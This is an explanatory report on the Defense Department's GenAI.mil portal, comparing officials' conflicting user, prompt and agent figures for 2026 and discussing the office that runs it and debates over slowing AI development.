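# GenAI.mil and the Claim of 2 Million Users in One Week

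## What GenAI.mil is and who runs it

In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that GenAI.mil, a Defense Department website, had drawn more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). In the same week James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the site since it opened (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

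GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's web portal to commercial generative AI, software that writes text, computer code and other material in answer to typed requests. The department opened it in December 2025 to its whole workforce of about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offers government versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok. Many official documents about the portal use the name Department of War, which the department has also used since September 2025 under an executive order, though only Congress can change its legal name.

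### What a user finds on the portal

Staff reach GenAI.mil from a work computer. According to Lane, in *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, an Air Force news article on the launch, they need a common access card (the department's smart identity card) and a connection to the department's nonclassified network. A green banner at the top of the page shows the rules on what they may share there. Users also see a reminder to double-check everything the model gives them.

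The basic function is chat. The user types a request, called a prompt, and the model answers in ordinary language, much as the public versions of Gemini or ChatGPT do. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) also lists file uploads, answers drawn from the user's own documents, web search, saved chats and "deep research", in which a model works through many sources and writes a longer report.

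A language model on its own writes from patterns it learned in training, so it has no access to a unit's own files or last week's news. The portal addresses this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the user's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Web grounding does much the same with results from Google Search. At the launch, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that runs the portal, claimed in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that grounding ensures reliable outputs and sharply cuts the risk of invented ones. The claim of reliability goes too far, because a model can misread a good passage or rely on a bad one. This is presumably why the reminder to double-check is there.

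Users can also build agents, which on GenAI.mil are models set up with standing instructions, documents or tools for a recurring task. With Google Cloud's Agent Designer, users describe the task in plain language and write no code. Google's examples are ordinary office work, such as drafting pre-meeting reading, writing award nominations for employees, or breaking a large project into a checklist with deadlines. ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for the portal, has a similar feature called "custom GPTs", along with files and projects, the Department of War announced at its release. One suggested use is filling out travel forms, according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work cited in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Starshield AI's Grok for Government lets users choose between faster and more deliberate modes of reasoning and save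 "playbooks" for reuse, according to the Department of War.

In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine that covers more than 50,000 defense policy documents, from another department platform to GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). Stanley said the new location was open to all employees and would help bring the tool new customers. Someone who visits GenAI.mil only to look up a policy may or may not count as a user, depending on how the department defines the term.

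### What users may put into it

The portal exists largely because staff may not paste controlled unclassified information, or CUI, into a public chatbot. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) explains that CUI is sensitive government information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. It includes some personnel records and technical data, and therefore much routine defense paperwork. A defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) said that such material obviously could not go into a commercial model, and that engineers had therefore built the military version of ChatGPT in a separate environment. Google promised not to train its public models on the department's data, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025).

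All three models are approved at Impact Level 5 (IL5). The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, and Vincent reports that IL5 is the highest grade for services that store and process nonpublic, unclassified data. A user may therefore upload a draft contract containing CUI and ask for a summary, but may not upload a secret document. The grade covers how the data is protected, not whether the summary is accurate.

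Mazol said in September that the department would also put frontier models, the most capable available, on its secret and top-secret networks. GenAI.mil is currently a tool for unclassified desk work, and OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use OpenAI's models for combat. These limits matter for the claim of 2 million users in a week. That would be about two-thirds of everyone eligible, and many eligible people do mostly classified work or spend little of the week at a desk.

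### From in-house chatbots to three commercial models

Before GenAI.mil, the department's laboratories and offices built their own generative AI tools for staff. Mazol called these "homebrew" models and said about 80,000 people were then using generative AI. One was NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the department's nonclassified network, NIPRNet. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it and the Air Force rolled it out in June 2024, according to ExecutiveGov. The laboratory described it as an "experimental bridge" while the Air Force kept looking at what industry could offer.

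The Air Force set NIPRGPT's last day for 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened, and a spokesperson confirmed that GenAI.mil was replacing it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. DefenseScoop reported that users would lose their chat histories and workspaces, that uploaded files would not transfer automatically, and that the Air Force had provided no tool for exporting them. Air Force users who relied on NIPRGPT had a strong reason to try GenAI.mil that month.

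By early February 2026, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Coast Guard was the exception. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke explicitly of phasing out older systems, but the Army's choice of GenAI.mil did not in itself shut down the Army's own older tools.

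The CDAO traced the portal to an AI mandate that President Donald Trump issued in July 2025. A small unit called the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell led the work, and the portal launched about five months after the mandate, following what GovCIO Media's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale* called a "frantic sprint". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the portal in a memo to all staff on 9 December 2025, told them to start using it at once, and promised that Google's Gemini would be the first of several models (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*).

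The other models took longer to arrive than the first announcements suggested. The department signed an agreement with xAI, the developer of Grok, the same month and expected to add the model "soon" (Department of War, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*). It announced its plan for ChatGPT in February 2026 (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), and in June an OpenAI official still expected deployment in early July. Both models arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing. Until then, GenAI.mil had been a link to the department's version of Gemini. Now a user could get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez put it in the official news article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

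The department was already reporting 1.7 million users on the day ChatGPT and Grok arrived, so Gemini alone had attracted them. Less than a month later, Stanley gave his figure of 2 million users in one week. ChatGPT and Grok are well known and could plausibly have brought a burst of curious visitors, but their arrival cannot explain why Mazol was still giving the August total.

GenAI.mil does not offer Claude, Anthropic's model. In December 2025, officials named Claude among the models that would follow Gemini, but a dispute over terms ended the plan. Vincent reports that Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the freedom to use any AI product it bought for all purposes it considered lawful. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon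 ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems.

Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a separate designation made under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. In the meantime, the ruling lets the department keep barring Claude.

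### The office in charge

A December 2021 memo established the CDAO. The new office merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had set up in 2018, with three other groups that worked on data and digital services, according to the CDAO website. At first the office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. The CDAO (2025) said the move would speed up the adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called it "an effective demotion", and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's first director warned that the military would take it to mean that AI was not a priority.

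GenAI.mil opened less than four months later, with Michael as one of its chief promoters. Stanley took over the CDAO in January 2026. The office has since set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to speed adoption, and by July its members were working with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

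Mazol is a deputy in Michael's office. The two officials whose September figures disagree therefore work under the same undersecretary, in the part of the department that built and promotes the portal. Both have a stake in the portal, but they should have access to the same records.

On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that its existing programs would continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September Trump had ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. The new name does not reflect a technical advance. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human-level intelligence.

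The office's new name came with a redesigned website. Earlier versions of the site named a wider group of officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that by late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, and that Pentagon spokespersons gave no updated account of how the office was organized. The page does not show which official keeps the count of GenAI.mil's users.

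### Daily, weekly, monthly and cumulative users

Suppose ten people open the portal on the first Monday of a month, and three of them return on the Wednesday of the following week. Nobody else ever visits.

Suppose ten people use a service on the Monday it opens, three of them return on Wednesday of the following week, and nobody uses it again. Cumulative users are all the people who have used the service at least once since it opened. That number can never fall, so it is still ten a year later. Weekly users are the different people who used the service at least once in a given week, so there are ten in the first week and three in the second. Daily users number ten on that Monday, three on that Wednesday and zero on every other day. There are ten monthly users that month and none the next.

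A person counts once in each measure, however often he or she logs in, so weekly users can never outnumber cumulative users at the end of the same week. If only 1.7 million people had ever used GenAI.mil, 2 million different people could not have used it in the past week. This limit doesn't apply if "users" means something other than different people. For example, if three people each try Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, adding up the users of each model gives a total of nine.

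Loose wording also makes it hard to tell which measure is meant. Mazol said that 1.7 million people "have used" the portal, which is a cumulative count, but Harper's report of the speech began with the 1.7 million who "use" it. Michael made a bigger error in June 2026, when he said that 1.5 million people in the department were "using AI every day", as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. He had almost certainly mistaken a cumulative count for a daily one. Eleven days later the CDAO said that 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at all, and in September Mazol said that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day.

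## What officials have said about the number of users

Nextgov and Defense One, two trade publications that share articles, reported the figure of 2 million on 24 September 2026. According to Graham's headline, a "top DOD official" said that GenAI.mil "saw more than 2 million users in one week". The official is Stanley, but the headline does not quote him directly or specify which week he meant and what he counted as a user.

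Stanley had appeared two days earlier at DefenseTalks, a DefenseScoop conference where Mazol also spoke. Harper's article on both men's remarks quotes Stanley on AI agents and a shortage of computing capacity, but its only user counts come from Mazol. A figure of 2 million would have been the biggest news in the article, so Stanley may have given it somewhere else that week. Alternatively, Harper may have missed it, or left it out because it conflicted with what Mazol had said.

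On 22 September, Mazol gave a cumulative count of users, saying that "1.7 million of our 3 million [personnel] have used GenAI.mil", along with the frontier models on it.

The two figures cannot both be right if both count people, because weekly users cannot outnumber cumulative users. Even allowing for rounding, Mazol's total is at least 250,000 lower than Stanley's weekly figure. The timing does not explain the gap, because Graham's article appeared within two days of Mazol's speech, so Stanley's week must have been over, or nearly over, when Mazol gave the lower number.

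### The running total since December 2025

Officials have given a total every few weeks since the winter, and the earlier totals help in judging the two from September. The lowest, roughly 800,000 users since launch, comes from an AI conference. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon’s Generative AI Push is ‘Game-Changing,’ Official Says* reported that figure, along with a description of the portal as "game-changing" by Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense in Michael's directorate. If the count was cumulative, the conference took place before February, because a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop on 2 February that the portal had reached 1.1 million unique users. A week later the Department of War announced that the portal had passed one million users.

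In April, Glassman said there were more than 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop (2026). CDO Magazine took its May figure of 1.3 million from a LinkedIn post by Michael's office. The figures attributed to officials in June differed. Michael said 1.5 million on 12 June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). *GenAI.mil*, a sponsored article about Google's work on the portal published by the defense communications association AFCEA, attributes a figure of more than 1.3 million to Hegseth for the same month.

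In late June the Department of War put the total at over 1.6 million users. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) gave the figure as 1.7 million four days later. In August a Google employee spoke of 1.7 million "active" users, a stronger term than any official had used in writing, since an active user is normally someone who has returned recently.

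| Date | Number | Wording | Who gave it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably before February 2026 | 800,000 | "roughly 800,000 unique users since its launch" | Reported with Glassman's remarks | GovCIO Media & Research |
| 2 February | 1.1 million | "1.1 million unique users" to date | Unnamed Pentagon official | DefenseScoop |
| 9 February | Over 1 million | "surpassed one million unique users" | Press release | Department of War |
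| 23 April | 1.2 million | "more than 1.2 million discrete users" | Glassman | DefenseScoop |
| 22 May | 1.3 million | "1.3 million users" | Michael's office, on LinkedIn | CDO Magazine |
| June | 1.3 million | "more than 1.3 million unique users" | Hegseth | AFCEA |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | "using AI every day" | Michael | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | 1.6 million | "Over 1.6 million Department personnel have used GenAI.mil" | Press release | Department of War |
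| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | "almost 1.7M users" | Headline | Kelley |
| August | 1.7 million | "active" | A Google employee | – |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | "have used GenAI.mil" | Mazol | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | "more than 2 million users in one week" | Stanley | Graham |

"Unique" and "discrete" both mean that each person counts once. The February and late-June wording is plainly cumulative. The rest of the series up to July is also consistent with a cumulative count, because the totals climb steadily, while weekly or daily counts would probably dip at times, such as over holidays. The wording leaves unclear whether opening the page is enough to make someone a user or whether the person has to send a prompt.

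The portal gained about 140,000 new users a week between its opening and early February. Over the next eleven weeks the average fell to about 10,000 a week, though this is a loose estimate because officials rounded their figures. Growth then picked up again, with the total rising by about half a million in the ten weeks between Glassman's April figure and Kelley's July figure, or 50,000 a week.

After that the published total stopped growing. The figures for July, August and September are all 1.7 million or just under it, although the portal added two famous chatbots during those almost twelve weeks. The most likely explanation is that officials kept quoting the July number. GenAI.mil may instead have run out of people to attract, since a mechanic or an infantry private has less reason to open it than a budget analyst. But an abrupt stop right after two months of fast growth would be surprising,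 and the arrival of ChatGPT should have drawn in at least some people who had ignored Gemini.

Officials seem to have combined newer and older figures before. The LinkedIn post in May gave figures of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts. Hegseth's June remarks gave the same number of users but 77 million prompts, which suggests that someone had updated the prompt count but not the user count.

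### How the September figures might fit together

If Mazol's total was out of date, it is easy to believe that 2 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once. If the portal had kept gaining 50,000 people a week after 2 July, it would have passed 2 million cumulative users in mid-August and reached about 2.3 million by the time he spoke. At half that pace, it would still have reached 2 million by late September.

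It is much harder to believe that 2 million people used it in a single week. The cumulative total was 2.3 million, so about 87 percent of everyone who had ever tried the portal would have had to use it within the same seven days. That total would include people who looked at it once in December and forgot about it. Mazol put the number of people who use generative AI nearly every day at half a million. Many others must use it once or twice a week, but his figure is no evidence that almost everyone returns every week.

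The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August could have brought in many new users. Growing from 1.7 million users to 2 million by 22 September would have required nearly 100,000 new users a week, and the portal grew faster than that in its first two months. But the new users would account for only 300,000 of Stanley's 2 million, so all 1.7 million earlier users would also have had to log in during the same week.

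Stanley's figure and Mazol's total could both be accurate if Stanley's counted visits. Half a million people opening the portal on each of five working days would make 2.5 million daily visits in a week. Software that tracks usage often reports the number of users for each day, and adding up five of those daily numbers would give well over 2 million "users" for the week. Adding together the user counts for Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok would also inflate the figure, though a great many people would have to have tried more than one model in the same week.

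Duplicate accounts are a weaker explanation. Some people may well have more than one account, such as a reservist who also works for the department as a civilian. But if both officials took their figures from the same log-in records, duplicates would raise both totals, and the weekly number still could not exceed the cumulative one.

Mazol and Stanley may also have counted different groups of people. Mazol spoke of people who had used GenAI.mil "and the frontier models" on it. If he meant people who had sent a request to a model, his total would exclude anyone who visited only to look up a policy in the GAMECHANGER search engine, while Stanley's might include them. This could explain some of the gap, but it would require several hundred thousand people to have searched for policies without ever trying the chatbot, and nearly all of the chatbot's users would still have had to visit in the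 same week.

The phrase "in one week" may also have become attached to the wrong number. Stanley could have said, for example, that the portal had passed 2 million total users that week, and he or an editor could have mistakenly turned that total into a weekly count. There is no record of him saying this, but it would fit the growth in the spring and would mean that Mazol's figure of 1.7 million was simply out of date.

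The figure could be a real weekly count of 2 million people only if what Mazol said was badly out of date and almost every user returned in the same week, both of which are unlikely. A count of visits or a slip in the wording would take only one ordinary mistake. The slip seems a little more likely because the department had been giving out cumulative totals all year, not weekly ones. However, the arithmetic for visits works without changing anything Mazol said.

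### From 1.5 million users to 1.5 million daily users

Michael made his mistaken remark about daily use at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 12 June. According to Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), the event included a fireside chat between Michael and Dan Patt, a senior fellow at the institute. Speakers in fireside chats usually talk without a script, and Michael's remark about 1.5 million people "using AI every day" sounds improvised.

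News outlets differed in how they reported Michael's "every day". DefenseScoop printed the whole quotation but left those words out of its headline and opening sentence, where it wrote only that 1.5 million people use the portal. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, also wrote that 1.5 million workers "now use" it. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* took Michael literally and credited GenAI.mil with "1.5 million daily users", nearly half of the workforce.

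The Next Web's use of "daily" matches what Michael had said. But if the figure counted only GenAI.mil users, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried it would have been using it every day, based on the department's total of 1.6 million later that month. Michael said "AI" rather than "GenAI.mil", so he may have been including other software, though it is difficult to think of any that would add a million daily users to Mazol's figure of half a million.

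The department's suppliers have used the word "user" even more loosely. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". The department gave its own figure of just over one million the same day. OpenAI had evidently counted everyone with access, rather than only those who had logged in. Jonathan Hudgins, a manager in the Google division that sells to governments, similarly told AFCEA that a new version of Gemini had become available to "3 million users within the department". Fortune (2026) was more careful in September and wrote that 3 million workers had been given access.

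Officials have used "user" to mean anyone allowed to open GenAI.mil, anyone who has opened it at least once, or anyone who opens it every day. Their figures for 2026 therefore range from half a million to 3 million, and each is defensible under some definition.

### The starting point of 80,000

Officials measure the growth of AI in the department from a base of 80,000 users, but they give different dates for that figure. Mazol said that roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration came in, in January 2025. According to DefenseScoop, Michael gave the same figure for December 2025.

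The Next Web again changed what the number referred to, reporting that 80,000 people used GenAI.mil at its launch and that use surged after the department added Gemini. This order of events is wrong, because the portal launched with Gemini. The same article says ChatGPT and Grok were already on the portal in June, more than two months before they were added.

The 80,000 figure may come from an earlier count of NIPRGPT users. *Air Force's ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (Albon, 2024) reported that number in September 2024 for NIPRGPT, the chatbot that the Air Force had opened that June. The match could be a coincidence, but right after giving his figure, Mazol mentioned the "homebrew" models of the Air Force Research Laboratory, which built NIPRGPT.

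If that is the source, the baseline covers a single experimental tool and dates from four months before Trump took office and almost fifteen months before GenAI.mil opened. In that case, the number of people in the department who had tried generative AI by December 2025 was almost certainly well above 80,000, because NIPRGPT kept running until the end of that year and other parts of the department had their own tools. Michael told his audience in June that staff already knew what AI could do from using it in their private lives.

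How fast the growth looks depends heavily on the starting date. The increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million users, nearly nineteenfold, took six months if the count starts where Michael put it, seventeen months from Mazol's date, and twenty-one months from Albon's article. The comparison also mixes users of older tools with users of a new one. A GenAI.mil user in January 2026 might well have been using NIPRGPT in November, in which case the department had changed that person's software but had not gained a new AI user.

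For the portal alone, the natural starting point is zero users on 9 December 2025. Growth from zero to almost 1.7 million people in less than seven months is very quick, and calculating it does not require the 80,000 figure.

### What share of the workforce

The share of the workforce using GenAI.mil also depends on which estimate of the workforce is used. Mazol used 3 million, Vincent wrote of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and Michael said 3.5 million. A claim that 1.7 million users made up 42 percent of the workforce implies a total of about 4 million. The figures probably differ in how many contractors and part-time members of the military they include, though none of the officials explained what theirs covered.

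| Size of workforce | Share if 1.7 million | Share if 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million (Mazol) | 57% | 67% |
| 3.5 million (Michael) | 49% | 57% |
| About 4 million (implied by 42 percent) | 42% | 49% |

Stanley's figure therefore equals either two-thirds of the department or slightly less than half. Either share is believable as a cumulative total for a free tool that has been on people's work computers for nine months.

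Both shares are very high for a weekly count. The military includes several hundred thousand members of the National Guard and the reserves, most of whom train about one weekend a month. If the 3 million includes them, a large part of the workforce is away from government computers in an ordinary week. Others are at sea, in the field, in training or on leave. Two-thirds of the workforce would then be nearly everyone who was at a desk. A workforce of 4 million lowers the share, but probably by adding contractors, many of whom work mostly on their own companies' systems.

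Stanley's and Mazol's statements conflict on the number of people, not the share of the workforce, so the choice of workforce figure doesn't affect that conflict. It does affect comparisons between officials, because Michael's 1.5 million was 43 percent of his own workforce figure but would have been 50 percent of his deputy's.

### Stanley on calls for an AI slowdown

Graham also quoted Stanley as saying of the calls for a slowdown in AI development that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

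The phrase comes from debates over nuclear weapons, where it meant giving up your own weapons without waiting for the other side to do the same. In AI, the argument is that a country can slow its own laboratories but not its rivals'. If the United States held back while China went on, China would catch up or pull ahead. The dangerous systems would still be built, and the United States, despite having worried about them most, would have the least influence over how anyone used them.

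The Pentagon took the same position in 2023, after an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, said he knew that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", but he rejected the idea (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort. They wanted tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk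 backed him. OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI each developed one of the three models on GenAI.mil.

The obvious reply to Stanley is that hardly any of this is unilateral. The employees' letter asked for an international effort, and an agreement that also binds rivals is closer to arms control than to unilateral disarmament. Someone who thinks such an agreement is impossible can still reject the proposal, but their objection is then that China would refuse or cheat, which is a claim about diplomacy and inspection that needs its own evidence.

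Stanley's phrase fits some of the later proposals better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation for the leading laboratories. It includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but an American law would slow American companies whether or not anyone else followed, as in Stanley's comparison. The effect would depend on the size of the American lead. A wait of two or three months would be a minor setback if the lead were a year, but a serious one if it were only a few months.

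The number of people using GenAI.mil has little bearing on any of this. Staff use the portal's existing models to draft job descriptions and summarize reports, and none of the 2026 proposals would take those models away. A slowdown would mean a longer wait for the next version, which the department does care about. Hudgins boasted to AFCEA that Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached the portal on the day of its public release, whereas government users had once waited months. But for office paperwork, waiting a few months for a better model is an inconvenience and hardly disarmament. The military stakes lie in other uses of AI, such as planning operations and defending networks.

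Stanley said at DefenseTalks that the spread of AI into everything scared him, mainly because the department and the industry lack the computing capacity to run it all. According to Harper, Stanley wanted the department to match the size of a model to its task more deliberately, to reduce the cost of running it. For much of what people do on GenAI.mil, that would mean using a smaller model than the best one available.

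## What the activity figures show: prompts, agents and tokens

CDO Magazine reported on a May 2026 LinkedIn post that listed 57 million prompts and 1.3 million users, or about 44 prompts per user. The portal had been open for a little over 23 weeks, so the average user had sent about two prompts a week.

That is very light use. Someone who asks for a draft email, then a shorter version, then a friendlier one has sent three prompts in a few minutes. But a single prompt can produce a long research report, so the number of prompts is only a rough guide to how much work people did.

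The average also covers everyone who had ever tried the portal, including people who joined late. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) that GenAI.mil had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month. Most users therefore had nearly the whole period to send prompts, so adjusting for late joiners raises the average only to about two and a quarter prompts a week.

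More importantly, an average doesn't distinguish regular users from people who visited once. The average would still be 44 prompts if a tenth of the 1.3 million users had sent four-fifths of the total. Those 130,000 people would have sent about 350 each, or 15 a week, and everyone else would have sent about ten in more than five months.

### Did use grow along with the number of users?

By 10 March, 13 weeks after the launch, 1.2 million people had run 40 million "unique prompts" and uploaded more than 4 million documents, according to TechBriefly (2026). That is an average of about 3.1 million prompts a week. If the May total was up to date, users ran only 17 million more over the next ten weeks, or about 1.7 million a week, a fall of almost half.

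But the May total was probably out of date. The same LinkedIn post reported 870,000 agent sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. An official had already put the number at more than 1.1 million in mid-April, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Unless the two offices counted differently, the post's figures dated from about the start of April. In that case, people were sending more than 4 million prompts a week in March, and use was rising.

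Hegseth's cumulative total of 77 million prompts in June allows the rate since March to be calculated without the May figure. Users sent about 37 million prompts between 10 March and the June count, or 2.3 to 3.1 million a week depending on the day in June. This is no faster than in the first three months, although the portal had gained several hundred thousand users in the meantime.

The document counts support the same conclusion. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era*, an essay published in August 2026 by CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported that more than 11 million documents had been processed. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector and so has a commercial interest in the portal's success, but his figure is consistent with earlier official ones. If "uploaded" and "processed" mean the same thing, users uploaded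 about 310,000 documents a week both up to 10 March and from then until August.

The 11 million documents uploaded over 35 weeks average between six and seven for each of the 1.7 million users, or one every five or six weeks. A document can be a one-page memo or a 400-page manual, so this average is a poor measure of how much text the models processed. The pace of uploads held steady, so new users were either uploading very little or replacing earlier users who had stopped.

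### Half a million power users

Mazol's estimate of half a million "power users" in September suggests much heavier use. They would be 29 percent of the 1.7 million people who had tried the portal and 17 percent of the department's 3 million staff. Mazol introduced the number with "I would say", as Harper reported, and did not specify how many days a week counted as near-daily use. He also said "generative AI" rather than GenAI.mil, so he may have been including people who mainly use other tools.

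The estimate is hard to reconcile with the prompt totals. Half a million people sending one prompt every working day would send 2.5 million a week, which is most of the portal's traffic in the spring. If they sent ten a day, as someone who relied on a chatbot easily might, the weekly total would be 25 million, about eight times the spring level. Use may have grown a good deal by September, especially after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. If it didn't, most of the power users were either sending only about one prompt a day or doing much of their AI work elsewhere.

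Stanley's claim of 2 million users in a week has the same problem. At 3 million prompts a week, those users would have sent an average of 1.5 each. If half a million of them were power users sending one prompt each workday, only 500,000 prompts would be left for the other 1.5 million people, and at least a million of them would have opened the portal without sending a prompt. A weekly prompt total for September would be a good test of his claim, because it should be far above 3 million if 2 million people really used the chatbots that week.

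### How to build an agent without writing code

Agent Designer opened to all GenAI.mil users on 10 March. In the commercial version, according to Google Cloud, the user types a description of the agent, chooses which data sources it may use, and adds any reference files. The user then tests a preview of the agent by chatting with it.

An online training page by jeranaias (2026) describes how to build an agent on GenAI.mil. The user opens Agent Designer, clicks on the card for the main agent, and pastes in a name, a description of up to 128 characters and a block of instructions. The user then chooses a version of Gemini and clicks a check mark to save. Because the page supplies the text to paste, it estimates that the process takes three minutes.

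The agent in this example helps staff build small office applications with Microsoft's Power Platform. According to the page, Gemini without special instructions confuses the platform's formula language with other programming languages and invents functions. The agent's instructions therefore list functions the model must never use and require it to ask for the names of the user's data and buttons before writing anything. The agent is the same Gemini model with these long instructions attached, so the user doesn't have to retype them each time.

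Other agents can carry out multi-step tasks, draw on several data sources and be shared with a team, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Google Cloud also lists scheduled runs as a feature of the commercial version. Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, told Nextgov that large language models were turning from a chat interface into a platform that "can run tasks on its own". Yet some of the most popular agents on GenAI.mil in April drafted standard staff papers, such as after-action reports, for a person to review. An agent count treats a saved set of instructions the same as a system that works through a dozen steps.

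The agent count may also include one project several times. The same training page recommends a larger setup in which a coordinator passes each request to one of four specialist agents, for designing lists, writing formulas, automating tasks and finding errors. The department could count this setup as one agent or five, depending on its method.

### Agents built, deployed and used

In May, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 agents through its "Agent Factory". A month earlier, the department was giving a much higher number.

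| Date in 2026 | Agents | Verb | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | Over 103,000 | "built" | Breaking Defense |
| 14 May | Over 60,000 | "deployed" | Stanley |
| 26 June | "Hundreds of thousands" | "deploying" | CDAO |
| 13 August | 100,000 | "created" | CNAS |

Building an agent and deploying it can be separate steps. Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*, a guide to a similar commercial tool, describes publishing an agent, turning it on and sharing it as steps that come after creating it. If GenAI.mil works the same way, staff could have built 103,000 agents and deployed only 60,000 of them.

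Stanley's number was more likely out of date. His statement also gave the portal 1.2 million users, the same figure as in March, so both numbers may have come from an old briefing. The CDAO's June release suggests that officials do not use "deployed" very strictly. Its "hundreds of thousands" should mean at least 200,000, and going from 60,000 deployed agents to that many in six weeks would be an extraordinary jump. The release probably counted every agent built, since growth from 103,000 in mid-April to 200,000 in late June would take only about 10,000 new agents a week, half the pace of the first five weeks. Marcuse's 100,000 in August looks like the April figure again.

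Many agents never need to be used regularly. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes an elective in which 130 officers each completed an agent before graduating in the spring. One, a civil affairs major, took his agent to his next unit, but others may have left theirs behind. The officers may not have built these agents on GenAI.mil, but people learning to use Agent Designer there must have produced many practice agents too.

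Sessions are a better measure because they record someone using an agent. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense gave an average of about 180,000 a week, or fewer than two for each agent built. Even that average overstates the use of a typical agent, since popular ones may have thousands of sessions a week. If 30 agents had 3,000 sessions each, they would account for half the total, and the other 103,000 agents would average less than one session a week.

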